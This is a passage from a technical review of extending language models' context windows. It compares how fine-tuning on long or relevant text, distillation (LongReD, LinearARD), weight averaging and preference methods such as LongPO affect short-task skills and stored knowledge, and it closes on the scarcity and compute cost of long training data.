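Distraction by unrelated text can't explain the result on books, where the extra text comes from the same work. Unrelated text also didn't hurt the small models trained on stitched windows, which is hard to reconcile with the web results. Those models had at most 55 million parameters, and a new text always began after 512 tokens, a regularity that could make the old text easier to ignore.

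Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, offer an explanation that also applies to related text. Extra context makes the next word more predictable in principle, but learning to use it is harder for a model with limited data and capacity. The best window length is the one at which these two effects balance. Uzunoglu and colleagues consider this complementary to their own explanation, and their experiment on 2.5 billion distinct tokens cannot distinguish between the two.

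Zhu and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a 4K window for about 97 billion tokens and then with a 32K window for the last 3 billion, which resembles how developers usually extend a window. It averaged 52.9 on the short benchmarks, against 50.7 for a model trained at 32K throughout. Losses measured in models that had a long window from the start therefore probably overstate the loss from extension, since an extended model learns most of its knowledge in short windows. However, the extended model did much worse on long tests, averaging 2.7 against 9.7.

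### Fine-tuning with relevant documents

In pretraining, context length and relevance change together. Uzunoglu and colleagues separated them in a fine-tuning experiment on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro questions on law, health, economics and psychology, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. Every training question came with eight "documents", each a single sentence written by another language model. None, four or all eight of them supported the answer. The rest came from another subject, so a psychology question might follow sentences about pricing strategy.

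The eight sentences usually totaled 150 to 225 tokens, so this experiment tests the effect of relevance, not length. The models were trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights fixed.

More relevant sentences in training made the models better at using helpful text. With supporting sentences in the test prompt, training on eight relevant sentences instead of none raised accuracy by 26.1 points for the smallest model and 3.5 for the largest. When the sentences supported a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 14.5 to 18 points. With no sentences at all, the models had only their weights to draw on:

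| Model | Before fine-tuning | No relevant sentences | Four relevant | Eight relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.4 | 28.6 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.7 | 40.6 | 39.3 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.0 | 54.4 | 51.4 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 57.6 | 56.4 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.5 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 58.4 |

Accuracy without context falls from left to right across the last three columns for every model, and the trend is statistically significant for all but the 8B model. The drop is 1.7 to 6.3 points, which is modest next to the change in reliance on context.

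Fine-tuning with irrelevant sentences raised the 0.6B model's accuracy 5.2 points above its original score, while fine-tuning with eight relevant sentences left it unchanged. The hypothesis predicts this, since the model learned to read the answer from the relevant sentences and gained nothing it could use without them. The 14B model, however, ended 5.1 points below its original score after fine-tuning with relevant sentences, so most of the gap between its two fine-tuned scores comes from losing accuracy it had before.

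Uzunoglu and colleagues tested whether a change of format could explain the loss, since the training examples had always included eight sentences and the test prompt had none. When they added eight irrelevant sentences to the test prompt, the models trained on relevant text did not recover, and the gap widened slightly, to between 3.7 and 7.5 points.

They conclude that these models hold less knowledge in their weights. The evidence is equally consistent with the models retaining the knowledge but learning to look for answers in the prompt, even when the prompt is useless. The test questions were not in the training set, so answering them depends largely on facts learned long before, and a few hundred training questions per subject seem unlikely to erase those facts. Briefly fine-tuning the models without any documents would help distinguish the two explanations, because accuracy should return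 quickly if the knowledge is still there.

The effect also depends on the task. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models (up to 7.5 million parameters) on artificial problems, varying the number of worked examples in the prompt. With more examples, models relied more on them for operations on binary strings and for rearranging letters. Reliance did not grow for digit-by-digit arithmetic, and a simple cipher showed only a small deviation at the longest setting. The researchers also measured the size of the training updates, which they take as a rough sign of how complex a solution is. Updates shrank only for the tasks where reliance grew. They conclude that a model comes to depend on context when copying from it is the easier solution.

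### Feed-forward and attention layers

After attention, each Transformer layer applies a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Earlier research linked much of a model's factual knowledge to these networks. If training on relevant context discourages the model from storing facts, the updates should shift from the feed-forward networks towards attention.

Uzunoglu and colleagues found that the ratio of feed-forward to attention gradients in pretraining fell by 0.04 to 0.05 with each doubling of the window. In fine-tuning, the ratio was lower with eight relevant sentences than with no documents for all 20 combinations of model and subject, and significantly lower for 19 of them. However, gradients show how training is adjusting each part of the network, not how much knowledge the network ends up with.

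To test cause and effect, they fine-tuned three models on eight relevant sentences while updating only one part. These are the differences in accuracy when attention alone was trainable, compared with the feed-forward networks alone:

| Model | Supporting text | Misleading text | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +4.5 | −5.9 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | +9.0 | −10.0 | −1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.2 | −12.0 | −2.9 |

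Training attention makes a model follow the prompt more closely, whether the prompt is right or wrong. All six differences in the first two columns are statistically significant. The evidence on stored knowledge is weaker, because only the 4B model's difference in the last column is significant.

### When long examples helped

Zheng and colleagues reached an apparently opposite result with real fine-tuning data. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Long Helps Short*, started from the base version of Gao and colleagues' ProLong. They fine-tuned it separately on two collections of short examples and three of long ones, with 1 billion tokens each time, and ran nine short benchmarks:

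| Fine-tuning data | Mean length (tokens) | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | LAMBADA | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 568 | 61.50 | 54.69 | 32.92 | 64.44 | 53.41 |
| Tulu-v2 | 1,759 | 61.37 | 62.50 | 49.39 | 64.20 | 57.48 |
| LongAlpaca | 9,358 | 62.11 | 68.75 | 48.78 | 68.84 | 58.20 |
| ChatQA2 | 9,548 | 62.80 | 68.75 | 44.51 | 70.11 | 58.33 |
| LongMIT | 78,716 | 62.65 | 59.38 | 54.27 | 71.51 | 57.83 |

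All three long datasets have a higher average than both short ones. But the content of the examples evidently matters more than their length, because the long datasets lead Tulu-v2 by less than a point, while the two short datasets differ by four.

The lead over Tulu-v2 also comes mostly from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage and depends on close attention to the preceding text. On the other eight tests, Tulu-v2 averages 56.6, LongAlpaca and ChatQA2 both average 56.9, and LongMIT averages 56.1. The GSM8K scores also need caution because they probably come from a sample of 64 problems. All of them are exact multiples of 1/64, and none is possible on the full test set of 1,319 problems. In a sample of 64, the gap between 54.69 and 68.75 is only nine problems.

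Zheng and colleagues don't report scores from before fine-tuning, so "improved" here means compared with fine-tuning on short examples, not with the starting model. Fine-tuning on each of the three long datasets gave higher MMLU scores than fine-tuning on either short one, by 0.6 to 1.4 points, which counts against the idea that long examples damage stored knowledge.

They also exchanged parts between the UltraChat and ChatQA2 models. Giving the UltraChat model the other's attention weights raised its GSM8K score from 54.7 to 67.8, and the opposite exchange lowered the ChatQA2 model's score from 68.8 to 65.2. To test recall, they exchanged the feed-forward weights and asked 200 general-knowledge questions:

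| Model | Its own feed-forward weights | The other model's |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on UltraChat (short) | 40.7 | 45.7 |
| Fine-tuned on ChatQA2 (long) | 50.6 | 46.9 |

A test on capital cities showed the same pattern, with changes of about two points over ten runs. Zheng and colleagues conclude that long examples strengthen both parts of the network, whereas the stored-knowledge hypothesis would suggest that they weaken the feed-forward weights.

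UltraChat is a weak baseline, though. It has only 118 million tokens, so training on 1 billion tokens repeats it more than eight times, whereas ChatQA2 has 1.2 billion. As noted earlier, fine-tuning on UltraChat also lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score without any context extension. The result of the exchange may be due more to UltraChat harming the feed-forward weights than to ChatQA2 improving them. A swap with the Tulu-v2 model would have been more informative.

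### Do the two results conflict?

The studies agree that models fine-tuned on long examples rely more on context. Zheng and colleagues gave their models false statements, such as that the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang is a new city in the USA, and then asked whether it is in China. The model fine-tuned on short examples answered correctly 99.8% of the time, and the one fine-tuned on long examples 50%, no better than guessing. The gaps were smaller in similar tests on other subjects, where the short-example model scored 59% against the long-example model's 34% on technology, 65% against 44% on celebrities and 77% against 48% on sport.

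They told the model in the prompt that it "should know the new geography knowledge", so a model that accepted the false statement was arguably following instructions. The effect was still in the same direction as in the Qwen3 experiment, where training with relevant text made models easier to mislead.

On questions without supporting text, relevant context lowered accuracy in the study by Uzunoglu and colleagues, while long examples went with better recall in the other study. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested the hypothesis better because they kept the questions and the amount of text fixed and changed only its relevance. The datasets in the other study differ in subject, format, quality and repetition as well as length. A good collection of long examples could therefore reduce the incentive to store facts and still produce a better model than a poor collection of short ones. Neither study shows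 how much recall a model would lose by training on long examples instead of short ones of equal quality.

Mixing short and long examples is a possible compromise. Zheng and colleagues varied the proportions of UltraChat (short) and ChatQA2 (long) and found that resistance to false statements generally fell as the share of long examples rose. GSM8K scores were highest with an equal mix, while MMLU scores were highest with long examples alone.

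### Short-task checks in LongForge

Recent work confirms that the choice of long examples matters a great deal. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongForge*, present a method for measuring and generating long fine-tuning data. They compared two datasets of their own with seven existing ones, using 2,048 examples from each. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-4B three times per dataset and averaged nine short benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K:

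| Fine-tuning data | Mean length (tokens) | Mean answer length (tokens) | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFaith | 2,726 | 218 | 59.29 | 64.80 |
| LongMagpie | 6,051 | 729 | 61.35 | 68.08 |
| LongAlpaca | 12,409 | 265 | 61.94 | 68.76 |
| LongAlign | 16,974 | 201 | 59.89 | 66.70 |
| SEALONG | 18,465 | 253 | 56.07 | 60.21 |
| LongForge-1 | 18,803 | 535 | 62.42 | 67.97 |
| LongReward | 23,555 | 341 | 59.84 | 66.09 |
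| LongForge-N | 24,026 | 3,508 | 64.46 | 68.36 |
| LongMIT | 78,131 | 174 | 58.76 | 65.58 |

The total length of the examples does not predict these scores well. SEALONG and LongForge-1 have examples of nearly equal length, yet their averages differ by 6.4 points on Llama and 7.8 on Qwen. The same four datasets produce the highest averages on both models, and three of them have the longest answers. Longer answers may protect short-task skills because they give the model more text to learn to write, though Chen, Jia and colleagues did not test this separately.

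They checked whether the new data did more harm than existing long data, and it did not. They report no scores for the models before fine-tuning and none for short examples, so the check can't show whether long fine-tuning raises or lowers short-task performance.

LongForge-N offers an indirect test of the stored-knowledge hypothesis. Each of its examples asks about five questions on one document, and the answers together draw on 52% of the document's passages, compared with 12% in the seven existing datasets. If heavy use of the context weakened stored knowledge, training on LongForge-N should lower MMLU scores. It gave the highest MMLU score of the nine on Llama (60.06, with the others between 34.27 and 53.61) and the second highest on Qwen (75.21, against 75.44 for LongMagpie). However, its answers are also longer and more accurate than those in most of the other datasets, which could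 have outweighed a small loss of knowledge.

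## Restoring the original model by distillation and weight averaging

A developer who extends a model's context window still has the original model and can use it to correct the extended one. The usual method is distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs or internal states of another (the teacher). Here the teacher is the original model with frozen weights, and the student is the copy with the longer window. Unlike replay, which only repeats familiar kinds of text, distillation also trains the student on what the original model computed from that text.

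### LongReD's three losses

LongReD, the method that Dong and colleagues propose, adds three losses together at every training step:

total loss = L_long + α₁ · L_short + α₂ · L_spread

For Llama-3-8B at 32K, α₁ is 5 and α₂ is 10. The training tokens are split between the three losses in the ratio 4:3:1.

L_long is the ordinary next-token loss on sequences of 32,000 tokens. It adapts the model to the new context window without using the original model.

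L_short compares the two models on short text. Both process the same 1,024 tokens at normal positions, and training raises the cosine similarity between their hidden states, which Dong and colleagues also use to measure drift. They match only some layers, because matching every layer would leave the model little freedom to learn from long text. They choose the layers where the KL divergence between the two models' attention weights is largest, and also include the last layer, which directly determines the output. They match six layers in most runs and three in the 128K run of Llama-3-8B.

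L_spread extends the matching to distant positions without using long text. The original model reads an 8K text at positions 0 to 8,191. The extended model reads the same tokens in the same order, but with two jumps in the numbering. For a 32K window, the numbers could be:

| Part of the text | Tokens | Positions in the original model | Positions in the extended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 2,730 | 0–2,729 | 0–2,729 |
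| Middle | 2,732 | 2,730–5,461 | 17,269–20,000 |
| End | 2,730 | 5,462–8,191 | 30,038–32,767 |

With gaps in the position numbers, the first and last tokens are 32,767 positions apart instead of 8,191. Training pushes the extended model's last-layer hidden states towards those the original model produces for the same text without gaps. Dong and colleagues leave the middle layers out of this loss because those layers also carry information about position, which the matching could disturb.

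The location of the middle block varies between texts. Uniform sampling makes every location equally likely, while CREAM favours the middle of the window, where long-context models often miss information. In some randomly chosen texts, the beginning and end shrink to 16 tokens each, leaving an unbroken middle block of 8,160 tokens.

### Results at 32K and 128K

These are the results with a larger RoPE base and about 1 billion training tokens:

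| Model and new window | Training | Short-task average | Share of original | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 32K | Long text alone | 51.00 | 92.5% | 82.80 |
| | LongReD (CREAM) | 54.85 | 99.4% | 84.98 |
| | LongReD (uniform) | 54.56 | 98.9% | 84.08 |
| Llama-3-8B, 128K | Long text alone | 50.14 | 90.9% | 69.70 |
| | LongReD (CREAM) | 54.03 | 98.0% | 64.93 |
| | LongReD (uniform) | 53.85 | 97.6% | 68.41 |
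| Mistral-7B-v0.3, 128K | Long text alone | 40.68 | 79.6% | 44.63 |
| | LongReD (CREAM) | 46.30 | 90.6% | 58.37 |
| | LongReD (uniform) | 47.69 | 93.3% | 53.60 |

At 32K, LongReD almost eliminated Llama-3-8B's short-task loss and raised its RULER score. More than half of the short-task gain came from HumanEval, where training on long text alone caused a 20-point drop but LongReD scored 35.37, slightly above the original model. The score on MBPP, the other coding test, did not improve.

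Some of the gain could come from the short text rather than the matching. Dong and colleagues ran a control with ordinary next-token training on the same data, but its reading scores collapsed, as described earlier, so the overall averages overstate LongReD's advantage. On general ability, mathematics and commonsense alone, which is a fairer comparison, the original model averages 56.9, LongReD 57.2, the control 55.7 and long text alone 54.9. The matching therefore adds about 1.4 points over ordinary training on the same data.

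Pushing the hidden states back towards the original model's also brought scores back, which supports the idea that drift causes some of the short-task loss. The result doesn't separate the effects of drift from those of forgetting, since matching the original model on short text should limit both.

The 128K result is less favourable. Llama-3-8B's short-task average rose by almost four points, but its RULER score fell from 69.70 to 64.93 with CREAM and to 68.41 with uniform sampling. Dong and colleagues suggest that CREAM concentrated too much on the middle of the window and left other positions undertrained. The drop isn't explained by the fact that only half of LongReD's training tokens are long text, because the control used the same data and scored 69.64.

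Matching adds about 10% to the training time on the same data. Since much of that data is short, LongReD took no longer than training on long text alone at 32K (22.4 hours on eight A800 GPUs) and less time at 128K (33.4 hours instead of 42.8).

### How strongly to match

Dong and colleagues varied LongReD's settings for Llama-3-8B at 32K. The short-task figures below are averages of the five skill scores they report:

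| Setting | Short-task average | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 54.85 | 84.98 |
| No L_short (α₂ = 15) | 54.25 | 85.48 |
| No L_spread | 54.63 | 83.61 |
| α₁ = 2 instead of 5 | 55.05 | 86.03 |
| α₁ = 100 | 53.25 | 80.19 |
| α₂ = 100 instead of 10 | 54.98 | 80.40 |
| L_short on all layers | 54.65 | 81.47 |
| L_short on the last layer only | 54.58 | 82.24 |
| L_short on six evenly spaced layers | 54.38 | 82.53 |
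| L_short on 2,048-token texts | 54.58 | 83.20 |
| L_short on 8,192-token texts | 54.58 | 75.54 |

These choices affect performance much more on long inputs than on short ones. Setting either weight to 100 lowers the RULER score by more than four points, and a very large α₁ also lowers the short-task average. Matching all layers reduces the RULER score by 3.5 points and doesn't improve short-task performance.

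The largest loss came from matching on longer texts, where raising the length from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens lowered the RULER score by 9.4 points. To find out why, Dong and colleagues averaged the hidden states at each position over many texts, which cancels out the content and leaves a pattern specific to the position. In the model matched on 8,192 tokens, these patterns changed abruptly at the edge of the native window. Training the model to imitate the original closely inside that window seems to have made its hidden states there differ from those at the new positions beyond it.

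Either matching loss alone keeps at least 98% of short-task performance. The setting with α₁ = 2 beat the main version on both measures, so the published weights are probably not the best. However, the short-task differences are mostly below one point and could be noise between single runs.

### A less favourable retest

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LinearARD*, compared LongReD with a distillation method of their own. They extended Llama-3-8B to 32K with position interpolation and averaged eight short tests:

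| Training | Tokens | Short-task average | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 61.01 | – |
| Interpolation only | 0 | 33.50 | – |
| Long text alone | 256 million | 58.83 | 81.3 |
| LongReD | 256 million | 59.08 | 67.9 |
| LinearARD | 256 million | 59.30 | 81.6 |
| Long text alone | 4.25 million | 46.66 | near 0 |
| LongReD | 4.25 million | 47.93 | near 0 |
| LinearARD | 4.25 million | 57.45 | 67.8 |

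In this test, LongReD scores only a quarter of a point higher on short tasks than training on long text alone, and 13 points lower on RULER. In Dong and colleagues' own test with position interpolation, it gained more than four points on short tasks and lost one to three on RULER.

Two differences probably explain part of the gap. The retest used a quarter as many training tokens, so the model was trained on much less long text. Its short tests also include no coding, which accounted for about half of LongReD's gain in the original experiment. LongReD did better on the other two models in the retest. Mistral-7B-v0.1, for example, kept 97.4% of its short-task performance and scored 62.3 on RULER with LongReD, compared with 94.0% and 55.3 after training on long text alone.

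LinearARD trains the extended model to match the original model's attention instead of its hidden states. In the last layer, it measures how similar each token's query is to the queries of earlier tokens, does the same for keys and for values, and turns each set of similarities into a probability distribution with a softmax. Training then reduces the KL divergence between the two models' distributions. Yang and colleagues argue that this corrects the damage nearer its source, because scaling acts directly on queries and keys, while hidden states combine many later effects.

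The version that uses the least compute trains first on about 2 million tokens of short text with this loss, then on about 2 million tokens of long text in the ordinary way. With Llama 2 7B, the first stage alone gave a short-task average of 51.7 and a RULER score of 36.8. Adding the long text raised the RULER score to 63.2 and left the short-task average almost unchanged, at 51.9.

### Averaging with the original and training only attention

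Distillation requires running two models during training. Dong and colleagues also tested two simpler methods on Llama-3-8B with a 32K context window. One averages the weights of the original and extended models after training. The other updates only the attention layers and freezes the feed-forward networks.

| Method | General | Coding | Mathematics | Reading | Commonsense | Average | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
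| Original model | 68.18 | 41.20 | 30.12 | 63.78 | 72.54 | 55.16 | – |
| Long text alone | 65.39 | 29.32 | 29.50 | 60.98 | 69.83 | 51.00 | 82.80 |
| Averaged weights | 65.92 | 35.04 | 32.38 | 62.65 | 71.61 | 53.52 | 83.38 |
| Attention only | 66.82 | 39.20 | 30.16 | 62.26 | 70.78 | 53.84 | 85.86 |
| LongReD | 67.65 | 39.90 | 31.52 | 62.84 | 72.35 | 54.85 | 84.98 |

Averaging the old and new weights equally halves every change that training made. This recovered about 60% of the short-task loss and did not lower the RULER score. It can't fully restore the original model because the averaged model still needs the scaled rotations to process long inputs, and they also disturb short ones. Dong and colleagues report only this equal average, so another ratio of old to new weights might work better.

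Training only the attention layers recovered about 68% of the loss and gave the highest RULER score in the table. This makes sense because position scaling changes how attention is calculated but not the feed-forward calculation. LongReD scored one point higher on short tasks, and some of that may come from its carefully chosen short text. A developer who cares more about long inputs, or who wants a simple recipe, could reasonably prefer attention-only training.

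### Averaging checkpoints from the same run

Ettinger and colleagues also averaged weights for OLMo 3, but for a different purpose. They produced the final long-context 32B model by averaging three checkpoints from the end of its extension run, at steps 10,000, 11,000 and 11,921, and did not include the model from before extension.

Each training batch moves the weights partly in a direction specific to that batch. Averaging nearby checkpoints cancels some of this noise and keeps the changes they share. If all three checkpoints have lost the same skill, their average will have lost it too. The 32B model lost eight points in mathematics despite the averaging.

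Ettinger and colleagues also used averaging before extension. They merged two separate midtraining runs, which scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics, into a model that scored 69.7. The score after extension is 8.3 points below the merged model's and 5.4 points below the better run's, so part of the reported loss may be the loss of a benefit from merging.

Other developers also average checkpoints to reduce noise. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of pretraining, about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the later ones. Its developers wanted lower variance and a "flatter" solution, where small changes in the weights affect the loss less. Qiao and colleagues compared several ways of merging 25 checkpoints from a long-context run and favoured a simple average of the recent ones. They attribute its advantage over more selective methods,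 such as keeping only the largest weight changes, to the many small, consistent updates it preserves. Some of those updates may have caused the loss of short-task skills that a developer is trying to reverse.

### Preference training based on short answers

A model's behaviour on short inputs can also guide its post-training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It compares both probabilities with those from a frozen reference model, which discourages large departures from that model.

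*LongPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) creates the pairs without human labels. It takes a passage of up to 32K tokens from a long document and has the model write a question about it. The model then answers twice, once from the passage and once from the whole document. *LongPO* treats the answer from the passage as better because the model handles short inputs more reliably.

Ordinary DPO would take its reference probabilities from the original model reading the whole document, which it does poorly. LongPO takes them from the original model reading only the passage:

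loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y_s | long) / π₀(y_s | short)] − β · log[π(y_l | long) / π₀(y_l | short)] )

Here y_s is the answer from the passage and y_l is the answer from the whole document. π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant set to 0.1. The π₀ terms stay fixed, so they control how strongly each pair changes the weights. Chen, Li and colleagues add a next-token loss on the long sequences to stabilise training.

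They extended Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to 128K, then 256K and 512K, using the model from each stage to generate data for the next. Its MMLU score rose from 59.15 to 59.99 at 128K and was 59.51 at 512K, while its scores on three other multiple-choice tests stayed within about 1.5 points of the originals. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's scores fell slightly at 128K, from 74.28 to 73.64 on MMLU and from 67.15 to 65.70 on ARC-Challenge.

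Chen, Li and colleagues report much larger losses, of 10 to 20 points on most tasks, for both supervised fine-tuning and ordinary DPO on the same data. The DPO comparison is more convincing because it used LongPO's settings without the new reference. The fine-tuning run used a learning rate 40 times higher, which could account for much of its loss.

None of their short tests focuses on mathematics or code, the skills that declined most in several earlier models. *SoLoPO* (Sun, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested the public LongPO version of Qwen2.5-7B more widely. That version scored 32.32 on MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 36.86 for the original model. The average of five tests fell by only 0.7 points, partly because instruction following improved from 74.22 to 76.49.

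SoLoPO applies preference training to short inputs and adds a second loss that pulls the model's probability for the preferred answer on the long input towards its probability on the short one. Three SoLoPO versions of Qwen2.5-7B averaged between 48.12 and 48.97 on the five tests, close to the original model's 48.56. But ordinary DPO on long inputs averaged 49.01 in the same study. The long training inputs averaged only 7,500 tokens, well inside the model's 32K native window, so there may have been little damage to prevent.

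### Tests on larger models

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *OPSDL*, tested a related method on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The model answers a question from a long document, and the same model, given only the relevant passage, then scores each token of that answer. The training signal for a token is

A = log[ P(token | passage) / P(token | whole document) ]

If the model gives a word a probability of 0.6 with the passage and 0.2 with the whole document, A is log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, and training makes the word more likely on the long input. If A is negative, training makes the word less likely. The teacher changes along with the student, so this method doesn't tie the model to its original weights or outputs. If the model's short-context answers get worse during training, the training signal gets worse too.

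All three models improved greatly on long inputs. At 128K, RULER scores rose from 25.14 to 73.84 for the 7B model, from 46.69 to 80.94 for the 14B and from 54.02 to 84.31 for the 32B. Zhang and colleagues also tried LongPO with 5,000 examples of their own, and report that it failed to converge for the 14B and 32B models.

They describe short-context performance as preserved, but the 7B model lost ground on all four multiple-choice tests:

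| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.34 | 67.41 | 81.37 | 75.53 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning on long data | 71.66 | 63.40 | 77.09 | 71.51 | −3.7 |
| LongPO | 73.40 | 66.55 | 80.38 | 74.03 | −1.1 |
| OPSDL | 73.13 | 66.30 | 80.01 | 73.95 | −1.3 |

Both methods limit the loss better than fine-tuning does, and LongPO does slightly better than OPSDL. Zhang and colleagues give no such scores for the 14B and 32B models. The nearest evidence is the RULER score at 4K, which changed by less than half a point at both sizes, but RULER is a weak test of stored knowledge, mathematics or coding.

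## What long training sequences cost, and cheaper substitutes

Long text is scarce and training on it takes a lot of compute, so developers have tried building long examples out of short ones, and training on short sequences in ways that prepare a model for longer inputs. These substitutes could also harm short-context performance less, because the model keeps seeing text of a length it already handles well.

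### The supply of long text

Gao and colleagues counted the tokens in documents of at least 64K tokens, roughly the length of a short novel. The code repositories came from the Stack, and the other documents came from SlimPajama.

| Source | Tokens in documents of at least 64K (billions) |
|---|---|
| Code repositories, files joined | 98.8 |
| Books | 33.2 |
| CommonCrawl web pages | 15.3 |
| arXiv papers | 5.2 |
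| Single GitHub files | 2.8 |
| Wikipedia | 0.1 |
| StackExchange | under 0.1 |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | under 0.1 |

Documents this long hold only about 9% of SlimPajama's 627 billion tokens. Long code documents look plentiful because Gao and colleagues joined all the files in each repository into one document. Few single files are that long, and those that are tend to be low quality. A joined repository contains long-range links, since a function defined in one file may appear in many others. Gao and colleagues didn't sort the files by dependency because they expected an unsorted order to put related files further apart, so that the model couldn't rely on the most recent text.

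Models learn different skills from different kinds of long text. When code repositories were the only long text in its training data, Llama-3-8B scored 99.2 on recall but 61.2 on learning classification tasks from examples in the prompt. With books instead, it scored 94.9 and 72.2. With an equal mix of the two, it scored 96.0 and 73.9.

Scientific papers in PDF form are a newer source of long documents. Ettinger and colleagues converted PDFs from the web into text for OLMo 3, and the documents with at least 64K tokens contain about 240 billion tokens in total. Longer documents quickly become scarce, and only about 12,200 exceed 1 million tokens.

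That shortage matters more as windows grow. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a pool of 188.5 billion tokens for extending a model to 1 million tokens. The developers wanted similar amounts of text in nine length bands from 4K to 1M, but several bands at the extremes were sparse or empty. The pool's roughly 21 million documents average about 9,000 tokens each, so it would take more than 100 average documents to fill a 1M-token sequence.

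Copyright limits the supply of books. Books3, a large collection of published books, was part of RedPajama, the dataset from which SlimPajama derives, so some of the 33.2 billion book tokens probably came from it. *Stacked from One* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that allegations of infringement led to the removal of every online copy. The paper compares versions of Llama 2 7B that were extended using YaRN, with and without Books3 in the training data. On books cut to 32K tokens, perplexity was 6.32 with Books3 and 7.14 without it. There was also a gap at 4K, which is inside the native window. The original model scored 6.49 there, the version with Books3 6.15 and the version without it 6.83. Losing a good source of long text can therefore hurt performance on short inputs too, at least when the test text is also from books.

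### Selecting documents with long-range links

A long document isn't necessarily good training material for a long window. A log file can run to 100,000 tokens while each line depends only on the few before it.

Ettinger and colleagues tried to remove such documents with LongPPL's test for tokens that depend on distant text. Using Gemma 3 4B as the reference model, they compared its predictions with 4K and 128K tokens of context across 10 billion tokens of their data. For each document, they calculated the share of tokens that needed distant text and how widely those tokens were spread. They then tried dropping the 20% of documents that scored lowest on either measure, and dropping both the lowest and highest 20%.

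None of these filters beat one based on gzip, an ordinary file-compression program, which needs much less compute. The gzip filter drops the 20% of text that compresses most, which is usually repetitive, and the 20% that compresses least, which is often garbled. Ettinger and colleagues used it for the final model. Selecting for long-range dependence gave no added benefit in this experiment, but the data were scientific papers, which are mostly coherent from start to finish. The measure might be more useful on web pages or logs.

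Ettinger and colleagues gained more from changing how they packed documents into training sequences. The usual practice is to join documents and cut the result at fixed lengths, which splits many of the long ones. They switched to best-fit packing, which arranges whole documents to fill each sequence with few cuts and little padding. This substantially improved scores on long-context benchmarks.

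### Computation and memory

Attention takes more work per token as sequences get longer, while the rest of the network takes the same amount at any length. For a model with P weights, L layers and hidden states of w components, processing one token in a sequence of n tokens takes roughly

2P + 2 · L · w · n

arithmetic operations. The first term covers multiplication by the weights, and the second covers attention, averaged over all positions in the sequence. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, 4,096 components and about 7.5 billion weights that take part in these multiplications, which gives the following estimates in billions of operations per token:

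| Sequence length | Weights | Attention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 15 | 2 | 17 |
| 64K | 15 | 17 | 32 |
| 512K | 15 | 137 | 152 |

Training also requires a backward pass, which roughly triples every figure but leaves the ratios between them about the same. Going from 8K to 64K tokens nearly doubles the compute per token, and going from 64K to 512K multiplies it by almost five.

Gao and colleagues report that training ProLong took 2,200 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 GPUs for 20 billion tokens at 64K, and 12,200 hours for another 20 billion at 512K. A server with eight H100s would need about 75 days for both stages.

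The 512K stage took 5.5 times as many GPU hours as the 64K stage, though by the formula it should have taken only about twice as much work. The estimate is that low because only about 23% of the stage's tokens came from 512K-token documents, and Gao and colleagues blocked attention between documents, so the shorter ones needed no extra attention computation.

Much of the difference probably comes from splitting sequences across GPUs. During training, a GPU keeps intermediate results for every token until it has calculated the weight updates, and the results for a very long sequence don't fit in its memory. Gao and colleagues divided each 512K-token sequence among eight GPUs, with 64K tokens on each. Ettinger and colleagues divided OLMo 3's 65K-token sequences the same way, with 8K tokens on each GPU. Because tokens on one GPU attend to tokens on the others, the GPUs have to exchange data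 in every layer.

GPUs also lose time waiting because they update the weights together, so one that finishes a batch of short documents sits idle until another finishes a batch of long ones. Gao and colleagues reordered the batches so that GPUs working at the same time had similar amounts of attention to compute. On eight GPUs at 64K, skipping attention between documents raised speed by only 0.4%, but adding the reordering raised it by 11.7%. The benefit shrinks as the number of GPUs grows.

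Longer training sequences also improved performance on shorter inputs. Gao and colleagues took a model trained at 64K, trained it on 4 billion more tokens at either 64K or 512K, and tested both versions at 64K. The version trained at 512K scored 98.5 on recall against 95.0, and 32.9 on ranking passages against 28.0. On two other tasks it led by half a point or less. This may be because a long document contains many more pairs of tokens 60,000 positions apart than a 64K document does. But at ProLong's rates of compute per token, training on 4 billion tokens at 512K would take as much compute as training on 22 billion at 64K, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the longer sequences may not be the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

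### Token budgets

Ettinger and colleagues list the number of training tokens used to extend the context windows of models released up to 2025. The figures range from under 20 billion for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 2 to 840 billion for DeepSeek V3.1. GLM 4.5 used 100 billion and Kimi K2 used 400 billion.

The 2026 token counts vary even more widely, from 4 billion for an experiment in *PolicyLong* (2026) to about 1.9 trillion for a mid-training phase in *K2-Horizon* (2026). The counts for the Metis-1.6 models in *Think Twice* (2026) fall between these, as do those for the experiments in *TrajLong* (2026), which tests training data made from the work of AI agents.

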